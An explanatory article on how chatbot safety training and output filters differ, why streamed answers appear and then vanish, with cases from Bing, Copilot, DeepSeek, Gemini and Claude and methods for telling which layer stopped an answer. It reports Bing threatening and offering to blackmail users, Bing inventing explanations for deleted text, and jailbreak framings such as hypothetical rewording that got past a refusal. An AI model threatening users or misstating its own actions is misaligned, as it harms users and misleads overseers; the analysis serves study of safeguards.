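# Safety Training and Output Filters: Why Chatbots Show Harmful Answers and Then Withdraw Them

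## The points at which a chatbot's answer can be stopped

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and DeepSeek use a language model to write answers to typed messages. The companies that run them try to keep harmful answers from users in two main ways. They train the model so that it tends to decline certain requests, and they run a filter, which is separate software that checks users' messages and the model's answers. These safeguards act at different times, so users of some products see an answer appear line by line before a stock sentence replaces it.

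Roose (2023) published the transcript of an early case in *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, spent two hours with the new chat feature in Microsoft's Bing search engine. He asked what destructive acts its "shadow self" (Carl Jung's term for the repressed part of a personality) might imagine. Bing wrote a list that included hacking into computers and spreading propaganda, which then vanished and was replaced with "I am sorry, I don’t know how to discuss this topic." When Roose asked again as a pure hypothetical, Bing wrote a similar list, including hacking and misinformation, and it stayed on the screen. At least two more answers disappeared later in the conversation, one of them about a deadly virus and stolen nuclear codes. Fortune (2025) reported that DeepSeek's chatbot also displayed answers to politically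 sensitive questions and then replaced them.

The stock sentence was untrue, since the model had just discussed the topic at some length. Roose guessed that a Microsoft safety filter had removed the text. The way a chatbot generates text helps explain why a company would let a filter act so late.

### One token at a time

In Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), the company's account of the safeguards around that product, a large language model is a model trained on large amounts of text to predict words in sequences. The unit of prediction is the token, a word or piece of a word. Given all the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token it knows. The software around it picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the slightly longer text. For a message x and an answer made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the whole answer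 is therefore a product of single steps:

P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

While a chatbot is generating the first words of an answer, the rest does not exist yet, so nothing can have checked the whole answer. A harmless opening may lead to a harmful fourth paragraph. Because generation also involves randomness, the same question can produce a refusal on one attempt and a full answer on the next.

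A company can wait until the model has finished and then send the complete answer, which is the default when outside developers call OpenAI's models. It can also stream the answer, sending it piece by piece while the model is still writing. In a sample from OpenAI's developer guide, a joke arrives as "Why", "don't", "scientists", "trust" and so on, each in its own message. According to Microsoft's developer documentation, the full answer takes just as long with streaming, but the first words arrive sooner and people can read along.

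OpenAI's *Latency optimization* ranks streaming as the single most effective way to shorten a user's wait, which it cuts to a second or less. Writing tokens is almost always the slowest step. By OpenAI's rule of thumb, halving the length of the answer may halve the delay, while halving the length of the prompt saves only 1 to 5 percent. Long answers therefore gain the most from streaming, but they also expose the reader to the most text before anyone can judge the whole answer.

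OpenAI warns developers that partial answers are harder to evaluate. If a developer requests moderation scores (ratings of how likely the text is to be harmful) with a streamed answer, the scores arrive only once the full text exists. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, part of the documentation for a set of ready-made checks, describes two options. Developers can hold the answer until every check has finished, which is the default, or they can show it faster by streaming it while the output checks run. OpenAI cautions that with streaming, violating content "may briefly appear before guardrails trigger", a description that closely fits Bing's vanishing list.

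### The model, the service and the app

A chatbot has three separate parts. One is the model, which consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and the program that computes with them. The model takes in text and returns probabilities for the next token, but it cannot display or delete text.

The service is the software on the company's servers that controls what text the model receives, runs the filters, and sends the results onward. In 2023, Bing's service combined the user's message, the recent conversation, the top web search results and a "metaprompt" of standing instructions from Microsoft (most companies now call this a system prompt) into one input for the model.

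The app is the web page or phone program that displays text on the user's device, and what it displays can differ from what it has received. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) recorded the traffic between their own browser and five Chinese chatbots. When they asked Alibaba's chatbot Qwen who the leader of China is, their browser received a complete answer from the server naming Xi Jinping, but the page ended up displaying only a content security warning.

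This division explains two odd replies in Roose's conversation with Bing. When Roose asked Bing to show the answer it had just deleted, it replied that doing so would be against its rules. After a later withdrawal, it wrote that it had stopped because it "felt uncomfortable". The model wrote both replies, but the filter had probably removed the answers. Unless the service adds the filter's decision to the conversation, the model has no record of it and will produce a plausible explanation just as it produces any other text.

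### One question, from the keyboard to the screen

A harmless question can get through every earlier stage and still have its answer stopped at the last one. 404 Media's *Microsoft’s AI Will Delete Its Own Answers Before Your Eyes* describes a Reddit user who asked Microsoft Copilot what "gyatt" means. (It is a slang exclamation, mostly at the sight of large buttocks.) Copilot began a correct definition, stopped mid-sentence, deleted everything and proposed a different topic. Microsoft's general descriptions of its systems suggest the following route, though which part acted on this question is inferred from what the user saw.

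The app sends the question to the service, where an input filter checks it before the model writes anything. Microsoft's *Content filtering*, which covers the OpenAI models that Microsoft rents to other businesses, describes passing both the user's message and the model's answer through a group of classifiers, which are models that sort text into classes such as harmful and harmless. Copilot's input filter evidently let the question through, because Copilot began to answer.

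Many services search the web next, and an answer can be stopped at this stage too. Ablove and colleagues found that DeepSeek, Kimi (from Moonshot AI) and Baidu's chatbot sometimes ended a turn after receiving the search results but before starting an answer.

Safety training might have led the model to decline at this point, but it defined the word. An output filter checked the text as the model wrote it and flagged it somewhere in the second half of the definition. The service then told the app to clear the answer and display a replacement. Such replacements don't require a language model. OpenAI's advice on speed lists refusal messages among the texts that developers can write in advance, which is one reason users keep seeing the same few phrases.

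A chatbot's answer can be stopped at any of four points, and what the user has already seen depends on which one.

| Event | What stops the answer | When | What remains on the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model, in its own words | During writing | A finished answer that declines the request |
| Block | An input filter or an output filter | Before the user sees any of the answer | An error or a stock message |
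| Halt | An output filter | Partway through the answer | The text up to that point |
| Withdrawal | An output filter, with the app removing the text | After the user has seen some or all of the answer | Usually a stock message |

Companies use these terms inconsistently, especially "refusal". Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the current documentation for developers who build on its Claude models, lists three events under that heading. The model may decline, and the developer's program then receives ordinary text. A classifier may intervene during streaming, and the program then receives the text sent so far plus a marker giving "refusal" as the reason for stopping. Or the input may fail a check, which produces an error code. Only the first is a refusal in the table's sense, because software outside the model produces the other two.

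The same classifier alarm can also look different to users, depending on the developer's app. Suppose the classifier stops Claude after two sentences. The user sees a halt if the app leaves those sentences on the screen, and a withdrawal if it clears them. The service cannot remove text from a device directly; it can only send an instruction that the app must carry out.

A block does not show whether the model wrote harmful text, because blocks imposed before and after the model answers may look identical on the screen. If an input filter stops the question, the model writes nothing. But a developer can also let the model finish, check the moderation scores and then decide to display nothing. OpenAI recommends this procedure in its moderation guide, where "the model still generates normally" and the review comes afterwards.

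### What training changes and what a filter changes

Safety training changes the model's parameters, and therefore the probabilities in the product above. It makes the tokens that begin a refusal more likely in reply to a dangerous request, and the tokens that begin a recipe less likely. An output filter changes what happens to text the model has already written, without changing those probabilities.

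Suppose users send 1,000 cleverly worded requests for the recipe of a poison, and the model writes the recipe 50 times. Better training might reduce the 50 to 10. With a filter that catches nine recipes in ten, the model would still write 50, but only 5 would get past the filter. With both safeguards, the model would write 10 and about 1 would get past, assuming the filter works equally well on the recipes the model still writes after training, which it may not. These figures also assume that the service holds each answer until the filter has finished. If it streams answers instead, some users will have read part or all of a recipe before the filter catches it.

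Training and filters also differ in how fast a company can change them. A filter is a separate program with its own settings. An engineer can add a phrase to a list, or lower the score at which a classifier raises an alarm, and the new setting can apply to the next message that comes in. Hours are enough for that. The model's habits, on the other hand, are spread across all of its parameters, and no single setting controls how it answers questions about poisons. To change them the company has to prepare examples, train the model further, test whether the new version has become worse at something else, and then put it in place of the old one. (A classifier that needs to learn a new kind of harm also needs training, but it is usually a much smaller model with a narrower job.)

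There is little public evidence of how quickly companies change their filters. Microsoft wrote that during the preview period in early 2023 it was changing Bing daily, including by improving existing safeguards and adding new ones, but it did not single out filters. The safeguards it described included a limit on the number of exchanges in a conversation, because very long chats became strange, and the metaprompt, which is text that the service places in front of the user's message. The metaprompt falls between training and filtering. Like training, it changes what the model is likely to write, but a company can rewrite it in an afternoon because it is only text.

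Both safeguards make mistakes. A filter can flag harmless text, which is a false alarm, or let harmful text through, which is a miss. Copilot's deletion of its definition of a slang word looks like a false alarm. Bing's second list of destructive acts may have been a miss, depending on what Microsoft wanted the filter to block, but it is hard to imagine a rule that forbids the first list and allows the second.

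A jailbreak is a message written to make a model produce what its training taught it to decline. Ablove and colleagues mention added prefixes, added suffixes and hypothetical framings among the known methods, and Roose's "purely hypothetical" rewording worked in much the same way. A jailbreak targets the model, but to show a user harmful text it must also get past any filters the service runs.

Those filters run on the company's servers, so they are absent when someone runs the model elsewhere. Anyone with suitable hardware can do this if the model has open weights, meaning that its developer has published the parameters. The downloaded model still has any changes that safety training made to those parameters.

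## Recorded cases of answers shown and then withdrawn

Most of what the public knows about withdrawn answers comes from people who saw the text disappear. Companies rarely comment on single cases, and the text is usually lost unless the user took a screenshot or recorded the screen, so many accounts rest on one person's memory.

### Bing Chat in 2023

Roose's transcript of his February 14, 2023 conversation with Bing records three interruptions by what he took to be a safety filter. The first removed the list of destructive acts. The second came after Roose asked for the "ultimate fantasy" of Bing's shadow self. It removed the answer about the virus and the nuclear codes, which also included getting people to argue until they killed each other. The third came later, when he asked how Bing would hack into any system on the internet. Bing began to explain how it would talk bank employees into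 giving up customer data and nuclear plant employees into giving up access codes, then broke off. Each time, a short apology appeared in slightly different words, with a suggestion to look on bing.com.

The transcript has short summaries in brackets in place of the deleted text, and Roose's column about the conversation seems to blend the second answer with the third. When he asked Bing which line had triggered a "safety override", it replied that it did not know, then described an override as a system that monitors and filters its output. Roose had supplied the term himself, so the description may not reflect inside knowledge. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, called the conversation "part of the learning process", but Roose quotes nothing from him about the deletions.

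A reporter for Tom's Hardware saw the same thing shortly after Roose's column came out. When the reporter asked Bing who had harmed it, it started to name two students who had exposed weaknesses in it, Kevin Liu of Stanford University and Marvin von Hagen of the Technical University of Munich. The answer vanished, although Bing gave both names in reply to a later question. When the reporter asked what it would like to do to Liu, Bing started to write something like "I'll make him regret it", and that disappeared too. The reporter failed to capture either answer and vouches only for the gist of the second.

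The best evidence comes from Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, who posted a screen recording on February 16. Bing told him that it could blackmail, threaten, hack, expose and ruin him, and then the message disappeared. A press report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, quotes the replacement text, which matches word for word the first apology that Roose received. Two people in unrelated conversations would be unlikely to get the same sentence if the model wrote it afresh each time. According to another report in the database, Microsoft admitted in a blog post that week that Bing could be derailed in chats of 15 or more questions, which partly explains the threats but not their removal.

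Bing also deleted its answers to less dramatic requests. One user asked for a short story, and several hundred words of it disappeared about halfway through. Another, who had seen this many times, lost a paragraph on how scientists have described the behavior of frogs with destroyed brains, apparently because it touched on unconscious intentions. The same user found that asking Bing directly whether it was sentient ended the exchange at once, while asking indirectly could produce pages of text before a deletion. The user concluded that one program wrote the text and a second, running slightly behind, read it and could delete it at any point.

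Microsoft's account, last updated in April 2023, largely supports that guess. Its classifiers flagged potentially harmful text in search queries, in messages to the chatbot and in generated answers. After a flag, the service could keep the answer from the user, change the topic, or send the user to ordinary web search, which would explain why the apologies mentioned bing.com. None of these measures quite matches what people saw, though. "Not returning generated content to the user" suggests that the user never sees the answer, but users had often read most of it by the time Bing's filter acted.

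### Copilot

Microsoft later renamed the chatbot Copilot, and the deletions continued. 404 Media reported a case involving the slang word "gyatt", in which Copilot replaced its answer with a message that began "Hmm…let's try a different topic." Windows Report's *Another Copilot bug reported, it retracts responses to inappropriate questions* (2024) followed up a Reddit post about similar behavior. Its writer asked Copilot on Windows 11 some inappropriate questions, and Copilot answered them, then retracted the answers within seconds.

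Copilot immediately declined openly offensive or controversial questions, but it retracted answers to questions that had passed as acceptable until the answer was partly written. ChatGPT answered most of the questions that Copilot had refused or retracted, in a few cases with a notice that the answer might violate its content policy. Windows Report doesn't print the questions, so readers can't repeat the test. It also treats the retractions as a bug, though they look more like the result of a working filter that acted late.

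Microsoft (2026) says that the input classifiers in the current Copilot read the conversation so far as well as the latest message. It acknowledges that its safeguards may still occasionally fail to block harmful messages or answers.

### DeepSeek from January 2025

The largest group of documented withdrawals concerns DeepSeek. *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot* (Meyer, 2025), published in Fortune on January 27, describes two cases involving the company's R1 model. When users asked about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, the chatbot began to write about the 1989 massacre, in which Chinese troops killed hundreds of pro-democracy protesters. It then deleted the answer and displayed "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else." When asked about the suppression of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in the Xinjiang region, it wrote several paragraphs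 on human rights violations and then displayed the same message. A much smaller version of R1 that Fortune ran on a laptop answered questions on both subjects.

Four days later the German broadcaster DW published a more systematic test, *What questions will China's DeepSeek not answer?* (Li, 2025). Li questioned the chatbot in Chinese and English and noted the length of many answers and how long they stayed on screen.

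| Question about | Answer in Chinese | Answer in English |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Taiwan is a sovereign state | The official position | 662 words, deleted within seconds |
| Taiwan's political parties | Official slogans | At least 630 words, deleted within two seconds |
| The Tiananmen incident | Begun, then replaced | Begun, then replaced |
| "Reeducation camps" in Xinjiang | The official position | 677 words, deleted after two seconds |
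| Tibet and the Dalai Lama | The official position | 800 words, deleted within two seconds |
| The artist Ai Weiwei | No discussion of "specific cases" | 700 words, no deletion reported |
| Xi Jinping's removal of term limits | Stock sentence | Stock sentence |

The filter withdraws only answers that contain material it is set to block. In Chinese, the model mostly produced the official line by itself, which left the filter little to remove. In English, it wrote long and fairly balanced answers, and the filter removed many of them. The two seconds Li mentions began when the answer was complete, so a fast reader would already have read much of it. Li advises people who use DeepSeek in English to save their answers quickly.

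The question about Xi's term limits seems to have been blocked, since the chatbot gave the stock sentence without first showing an answer. When DW replaced "Xi Jinping" with "China", the chatbot sometimes answered, which suggests that the name itself mattered, at least for some questions.

The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders tested DeepSeek, Baidu's Ernie and Alibaba's Qwen around the middle of 2025. Its report, *Controlling information in the age of AI*, describes asking DeepSeek for a list of Chinese Nobel laureates. Several scientists appeared, but when the answer reached "Liu", the whole text vanished, presumably because the next name was Liu Xiaobo, the writer and human rights defender who won the Peace Prize in 2010 and died in detention in 2017. Liu is a very common surname, so the filter had probably received slightly more of the answer than the screen displayed. A comparison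 of the leadership styles of Xi Jinping, Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin also appeared and then disappeared.

Reporters Without Borders used more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics and found almost no difference between Chinese and English, French or Japanese, whereas DW had found a large one in January. DeepSeek may have changed its model or its filter between the two tests, but the organizations asked different questions, so it is impossible to tell from their results whether it did. When Reporters Without Borders asked the companies about their moderation, DeepSeek and Baidu did not reply, and Alibaba said it was "actively working to explore and build governance capabilities". DeepSeek has since described its filter in a technical publication. Traffic that Ablove and colleagues recorded from five Chinese chatbots shows that DeepSeek is not the only Chinese company to withdraw answers.

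### Why political cases dominate

Chinese companies have a legal reason to remove this text. Batke and Edelson, in *Service-Level Censorship*, point out that much of what people in China read and send online never reaches the "Great Firewall", the barrier between the Chinese internet and the rest of the world. Private companies censor it on their own services. In 2023 the government applied the same approach to chatbots with its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. According to Reporters Without Borders, the rules ban content that could incite subversion, threaten national security or harm the country's image, and require companies to uphold "fundamental socialist values".

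The measures make a provider responsible for what its model writes, much as a publisher is for its articles. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, and report it to the authorities. It must also correct the problem, for example by training the model further. Providers therefore have to work on both the model and the service around it. A company that streams its answers can remove a forbidden one as soon as its filter flags it.

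The law is probably only part of the explanation, because political withdrawals are also easy to study. Any journalist can ask about Tiananmen Square, knows roughly what the chatbot should have answered, and can print the deleted text without endangering anyone. Someone who saw half of a bomb recipe before it vanished would have good reasons not to post the screenshot. Asking for a bomb recipe is also risky, since companies can close the accounts of people who break their rules. The published record is therefore a poor guide to how often chatbots withdraw each kind of answer.

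DeepSeek's filter seems to remove an answer about Tiananmen Square after showing it, as Bing's did with the threats against Lazar. But the text DeepSeek removes may be accurate and harmless to the reader. When a company's filter labels an answer harmful, that means only that the answer breaks the company's rules, which may come from a government, the company's own idea of safety, or a wish to avoid embarrassment.

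### ChatGPT and Google AI Studio

There is much less evidence of chatbots showing and then withdrawing text that is harmful in the ordinary sense, such as instructions for weapons, encouragement of self-harm, or sexual content. The clearest examples are still Bing's violent fantasies and threats, which Bing could not have carried out. Nobody in these cases reported reading working instructions for a weapon before they disappeared. None of the cases involves Meta AI or xAI's Grok, but this is weak evidence that those products don't withdraw answers, because a withdrawal leaves no public trace unless somebody records it.

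In *Content may violate usage*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user complained that ChatGPT would write an answer and immediately delete it, displaying a message that the request might violate policy. The user had asked for simple things, such as an email about a survey deadline, and began taking quick screenshots. If the account is accurate, these were false alarms, but it comes from one person and includes neither the full requests nor the deleted answers.

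According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, automated tools check messages, answers and uploads, and a flag typically leads to a warning or stops the model from responding. OpenAI may also prevent the user from sharing the chat and, in rare cases, ban the account. For some biology and cybersecurity requests, an extra check may now delay the answer, which then either continues or does not appear, according to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*. If the service shows no text until that check is finished, an answer that fails it is blocked rather than withdrawn.

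The most detailed complaints from 2026 concern Google AI Studio, a site where developers try out the company's Gemini models. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?*, users describe a change that they date to around March 10. Before then, they write, the filter would stop an answer but leave the earlier text in place. One user gives the example of a fantasy battle scene that broke off in the middle of a word, followed by the notice "Content blocked". After the change, users report, the same notice appeared and the whole answer disappeared.

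Several people in the thread reported losing harmless text. One had asked for a scene in which a child sits in a café with his mother, eating ice cream, and the full answer appeared before the block notice replaced it. Another was recording the screen while the model wrote about a superhero freeing a young man from a slave collar. The recording captured the text up to the words "He is free…", after which everything disappeared. The user could see where the deletion happened but had to guess the cause.

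Someone who appears to work for Google replied that they had not seen the change and asked for a screen recording. They added that AI Studio was not really meant for creative writing and that the system generally seemed to be working as intended. Other users objected that they could not capture an unpredictable deletion without recording every session. The reply did not confirm that Google had changed anything, but several people independently described the same new behavior and one had a recording, so this is stronger evidence than the complaint about ChatGPT.

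The change mattered to these users because a halt had left the earlier text in place, so a writer could reword the last sentence and carry on from there. A withdrawal removed the acceptable part of the scene as well.

### Halts and faults

Some well-known interruptions stopped an answer partway through rather than removing a finished one. In late 2024, ChatGPT users found that an answer would break off with an error when it reached certain personal names, such as "David Mayer". As with DeepSeek's Nobel list, the filtering happened while the chatbot was still writing.

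*The locked chat* (EshAlora, 2026) is one user's account of six replies from Claude that were stopped between September 21 and 24, 2026. The chat was a thriller of more than six thousand messages in which the user's character is held captive. The first reply was stopped when the user stepped outside the story to ask why Claude had started showing its reasoning with every reply. It ended with no answer text, though some of the reasoning stayed on the screen. The user saw a notice that the model's safeguards had flagged the message, that this "sometimes happens with safe, normal conversations", and that the reason was "reasoning_extraction", apparently meaning an attempt to get at the model's hidden reasoning. The question went through after the user reworded it.

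EshAlora reports that at the end of the month, Claude could no longer look up earlier parts of the chat. Its tool for reading old conversations returned only a notice that a safety classifier had flagged this one. No warning had appeared, and the user could not tell which of the six stops had caused the flag. If it came from the first stop, as EshAlora suspects, a false alarm about one question kept the model from reading weeks of text.

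Users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, told 404 Media that its filter was frustrating. One said they sometimes closed the app when the filter "keeps popping", which could mean that it was blocking, halting or withdrawing answers.

An answer can also vanish without a filter. Reilly (2026), in *Copilot returning error "something went wrong"*, reported on June 13, 2026 that Copilot's answers streamed to the end and then disappeared. A Microsoft support moderator first attributed this to a service incident and later said the cause was a code regression, a change that broke something that used to work. Microsoft fixed it by June 16. This explanation doesn't fully fit Reilly's case, because the incident began two days after the post and stopped people from submitting messages at all, whereas Reilly's messages did get answers. But the trouble had started right after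 Reilly created and deleted an AI agent, and the browser logged an error in drawing the rows of the page, both of which suggest a software fault.

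## Working out which layer stopped an answer

A software fault was more likely than a filter to have made Reilly's Copilot answers vanish, although it looked like filtering. Someone outside the company can narrow down what stopped an answer by noting when the text disappears and what replaces it, reading the code that the service returns, asking the same question several times, and running the same model without the company's service. The later checks take more work, and the last is possible only for models with open weights.

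### Timing and wording

A model cannot remove text from a screen, so when an answer appears and then vanishes, something outside the model removed it. An observer can rule out a technical fault by asking harmless questions in the same session. If those answers stay and answers on one subject keep disappearing, a filter is the likely cause.

The layer behind a short refusal is much harder to identify when no text appears before it. DeepSeek's chatbot showed no warning when its input filter blocked a question, so Ablove and colleagues needed the network traffic to tell the block from a trained refusal. Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, ended some answers with a sentence from its filter that looked like part of the model's reply. The only other visible sign of the filter was a small pop-up suggesting a change of subject.

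Training can produce word-for-word repetition, as can a filter, which seemed to be the source of Bing's repeated apologies. In Ablove and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek declined 36 times with exactly the same text, ending "I am an AI assistant designed to provide helpful and harmless responses". The model had finished its answer normally, so no filter had acted. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) reports the same wording from DeepSeek's R1 model, whose censorship persists in the version that anyone can download and run without the company's filter. DeepSeek's filter displays a different message, which says the question is beyond its "current scope". An observer who has traced each of a product's stock phrases to its source can therefore identify the layer from the wording, at least until the company rewrites the phrases.

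### Reason codes

Developers who call a model directly receive a code along with the text, and Claude's codes are unusually clear. Anthropic distinguishes a refusal, a classifier's stop and a rejected input by the stop reason it sends or by the HTTP status, the number a web server uses to report how a request went.

| What stopped the answer | HTTP status | What the developer's program receives |
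|---|---|---|
| Claude declines in its own words | 200 (success) | Ordinary text, normally with the stop reason "end_turn" |
| A classifier intervenes | 200 (success) | The stop reason "refusal", with the text so far or none |
| The input fails a check | 400 (error) | An error message and no answer |

When the model itself refuses, its answer normally carries the stop reason "end_turn" rather than "refusal". According to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, "end_turn" means that Claude completed its response naturally. A classifier's stop is returned as a success, so a developer who monitors only error rates will miss it.

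The response also shows how far the model got. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that when a classifier acts before any output, the content is empty and the output token count is zero. If it acts partway through, the count is higher. When the developer has arranged for another model to retry the request without streaming, the response omits the first model's partial text, but a separate record still shows how many tokens that model produced. Another field usually names a policy area, such as "cyber" or "bio", though it may stay empty.

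None of these fields identifies the flagged passage, which may not be in the user's message. On Claude's Fable 5 and 5.1 models, the checks cover everything the model reads, including memory, files and web search results, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*. A question is therefore best tested in a new chat with memory and search turned off.

Gemini's codes distinguish a blocked message, which produces a "block reason", from a stopped answer, which produces a "finish reason" such as "SAFETY", according to Google's *Safety and content filters*. Another code, "BLOCKLIST", means that the answer contained a term from a configured list. But both stages also have a catch-all code, "OTHER", which doesn't identify the reason. Asking Gemini for the reason won't help, because the model gets no feedback from the filter.

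An error code may also come from a company other than the model's developer. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026), Microsoft's Azure cloud service returned a 400 error to the question "How do I hunt down a human?", which was sent to OpenAI's o4-mini model. The error message began "The response was filtered", although Azure had rejected the question before the model wrote anything.

*Code as a Weapon* (2026) describes a good way to investigate such errors. Its researchers used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weights OpenAI model, to classify requests for malicious code. They reached it through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to various hosts, and 123 requests came back with a 403 error. They then sent harmless messages such as "Say OK" to the same model from the same account during the same period. The model answered these in under a second, which ruled out an outage or an account limit.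 The host was evidently filtering requests before the model received them.

Software between the service and the observer can also rename a code. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports Claude's "refusal" as "content_filter". The new name is a better description, but it could confuse anyone comparing the tool's logs with Anthropic's documentation.

Some codes don't show which layer stopped the answer. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers asked an AI agent that ran on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 about the 20-year prison sentence of Jimmy Lai, a Hong Kong newspaper publisher. The reply broke off in the middle of a point with "An unknown error occurred". The same error interrupted replies about research into censorship in language models, one of which included a Chinese sentence proposing a change of topic just before it broke off. The subjects and that sentence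 suggest an output filter, but the code is equally consistent with a crash.

Misidentifying which layer stopped an answer can badly distort test results. *EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark built around questions hidden in stories, recorded content-filter blocks on 585 of 600 attempts with Claude Fable 5.1. The model scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 that got through, although several were among the hardest. Counting blocks as wrong answers would have ranked a strong model near the bottom.

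The opposite mistake is to credit a model's training when a filter stopped the answer. *BioDisclose* (2026), a benchmark of how much dangerous biomedical detail AI systems disclose, guards against this by recording ordinary answers, refusals and blocks separately. It gives blocked requests the safest score when it rates the whole product, then recalculates the rating without those requests. It also scores refusals by what they disclose, because an answer may open with a disclaimer and then supply the details.

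### What five Chinese services sent to the browser

People who use a chatbot's website don't normally see reason codes, but their browser may receive them. Between March 9 and 16, 2025, Ablove and colleagues used these codes to study Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen. With three experts on Chinese information controls, they compiled 80 potentially sensitive questions and put each into English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. They asked each of the 240 versions five times on each service, for a total of 6,000 tests.

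A program opened a new chat for each question, typed the question letter by letter as a person would, and saved the final answer shown on the page. Meanwhile, the researchers decrypted and recorded the traffic between their browser and the company's server. Any difference between the recording and the page was a sign that the service had stopped or hidden something.

Conference slides by Ablove and colleagues show the response to one question, "Tell me about mass surveillance in China." The server first sent links to web pages, including one from Human Rights Watch. It then sent an answer about state monitoring, the Xinjiang region and cameras in cities, a few words at a time. The answer stopped partway through a sentence about the cameras with the error "data_inspection_failed", and the page displayed only a content warning.

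Baidu-Chat's server, by contrast, sent the complete answer even when the page displayed only a fragment, sometimes just a word or two. When asked a question about the Cultural Revolution, it sent several paragraphs to the browser, but the page displayed roughly the first sentence. The researchers ruled out a slow browser as the cause because particular questions produced the same result across runs.

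In the recordings, answers stopped at four stages: before any processing, during the web search, after the search but before the answer, and during the answer. Qwen's error messages identified the stage. DeepSeek and Kimi used one content-filter code for every stage, so the researchers worked out the stage from what had arrived before the code. Doubao and Baidu-Chat sent no explicit error, so the researchers inferred the stage from a combination of pop-ups, stock phrases and missing steps, which makes those classifications less certain.

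All five services stopped questions at the input and output stages. DeepSeek, Kimi and Baidu-Chat also stopped some after the search, and Baidu-Chat alone did so during it. (Ablove and colleagues call every such stop a block, so their output blocks include withdrawals.)

| Service | Questions blocked at least once, of 240 | Most common stage | Share of the service's blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 | Output | 79% |
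| Kimi | 117 | Output | 53% |
| DeepSeek | 88 | Output | 62% |
| Qwen | 62 | Input | 74% |
| Doubao | 14 | Input | 89% |

A low count doesn't mean that a service discusses politics freely, because the table leaves out refusals and evasive answers that the model wrote itself. A company could get a low count by relying more on training.

When an answer was blocked at the output stage, most of it had often already reached the user's device. Interrupted answers from DeepSeek and Qwen were on average nearly as long as complete ones, while Kimi's were noticeably shorter. When the block came after the search, the browser had already received the search results, about 27 links per question on Kimi.

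Baidu-Chat and Qwen sometimes displayed a warning but left the full answer in place, so a warning does not always mean that a filter stopped the answer.

These results describe one week in March 2025. All five services have changed since January 2025, and Ablove and colleagues caution that the leaks into the browser may not last. A company could stop them by checking text before sending it, and an observer could then see only what appears on the screen.

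### Asking the same question again

Repeating a question costs nothing and needs no access to traffic. DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao were almost perfectly regular at the input stage: a question that the input filter stopped once, it stopped in all five runs. Output blocks were far less regular. Counting each question separately for each service, 349 were blocked at the output stage at least once, but only 29 of them in all five runs. (The paper's breakdown of the 29 by service adds up to 32, a discrepancy too small to affect the comparison.)

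When the same prompt is sent again, an input filter receives the same text and, if its rules are fixed, gives the same result. An output filter receives a newly written answer each time, which may or may not mention what the filter is meant to detect.

Suppose that a trigger term appears in an answer with probability p, that the filter always catches it, and that the runs are independent. The probability of five blocks in five runs is then

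P(five blocks) = p × p × p × p × p = p⁵

If a filter blocks every answer containing a certain term, and the term appears in 90 percent of answers to a question, the chance that all five runs are blocked is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. If the term appears in 60 percent of answers, that chance falls to 8 percent, although the chance of at least one block is still 99 percent. A filter with a simple, fixed rule can therefore look erratic from outside. "Who is the leader of China?" was among the questions that DeepSeek blocked most consistently at the output stage, presumably because it is hard to answer without naming Xi Jinping.

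Five uninterrupted answers are also weaker evidence than they seem. If the term appears in one answer in five, the chance of seeing no block in five runs is 0.8⁵, or 33 percent.

Web search may add to the variation. Among questions not blocked at the input, DeepSeek answered 88 percent when it skipped the search and 22 percent when it completed one. The search results may have brought forbidden material into the answers, but DeepSeek may also have searched more often for the most sensitive questions.

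Repeating a question is a good way to tell input filters from output filters, but not output filters from training, because trained responses vary between runs. Ablove and colleagues found that questions that drew a trained refusal did so in only about three out of five runs on average. When they asked Qwen in Simplified Chinese why Qin Gang, a former foreign minister, had been dismissed, one of five answers called it a normal rotation of officials. The other four mentioned his dismissal and reports of an extramarital affair.

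Refusing or evading every time doesn't prove that an input filter acted, either. Naseh and colleagues put 30 questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects to R1, and the model evaded or refused every question on 66 of those subjects.

### Running the same model without the service

The most direct check is to run the model's published weights on another computer and ask the same question. If the copy answers but the company's product does not, something in the service is responsible, though it could be a system prompt rather than a filter. If the copy also declines, training is enough to explain the refusal. The company may still filter the same subject, but the filter has nothing to remove when the model declines.

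This works only if the copy is the same model. Naseh and colleagues collected 10,030 English questions that R1 censored but three other models did not treat as harmful, then put them to other DeepSeek models. V3, the company's general-purpose model, censored about 13 percent. Six smaller models, which DeepSeek had made by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers, censored 0.3 percent or less.

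Fortune's laptop test, which used a much smaller version of R1, therefore shows little about how DeepSeek trained the full model.

Even the numerical format of a model's weights can affect what it refuses. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) examined a version of R1 that the search company Perplexity had retrained to remove its political censorship. A compressed copy, which stored each parameter in 8 bits to save memory, refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics, while the uncompressed copy refused none of them. Perplexity had been running the compressed copy in its service without noticing the difference, and fixed the problem by April 8, 2025.

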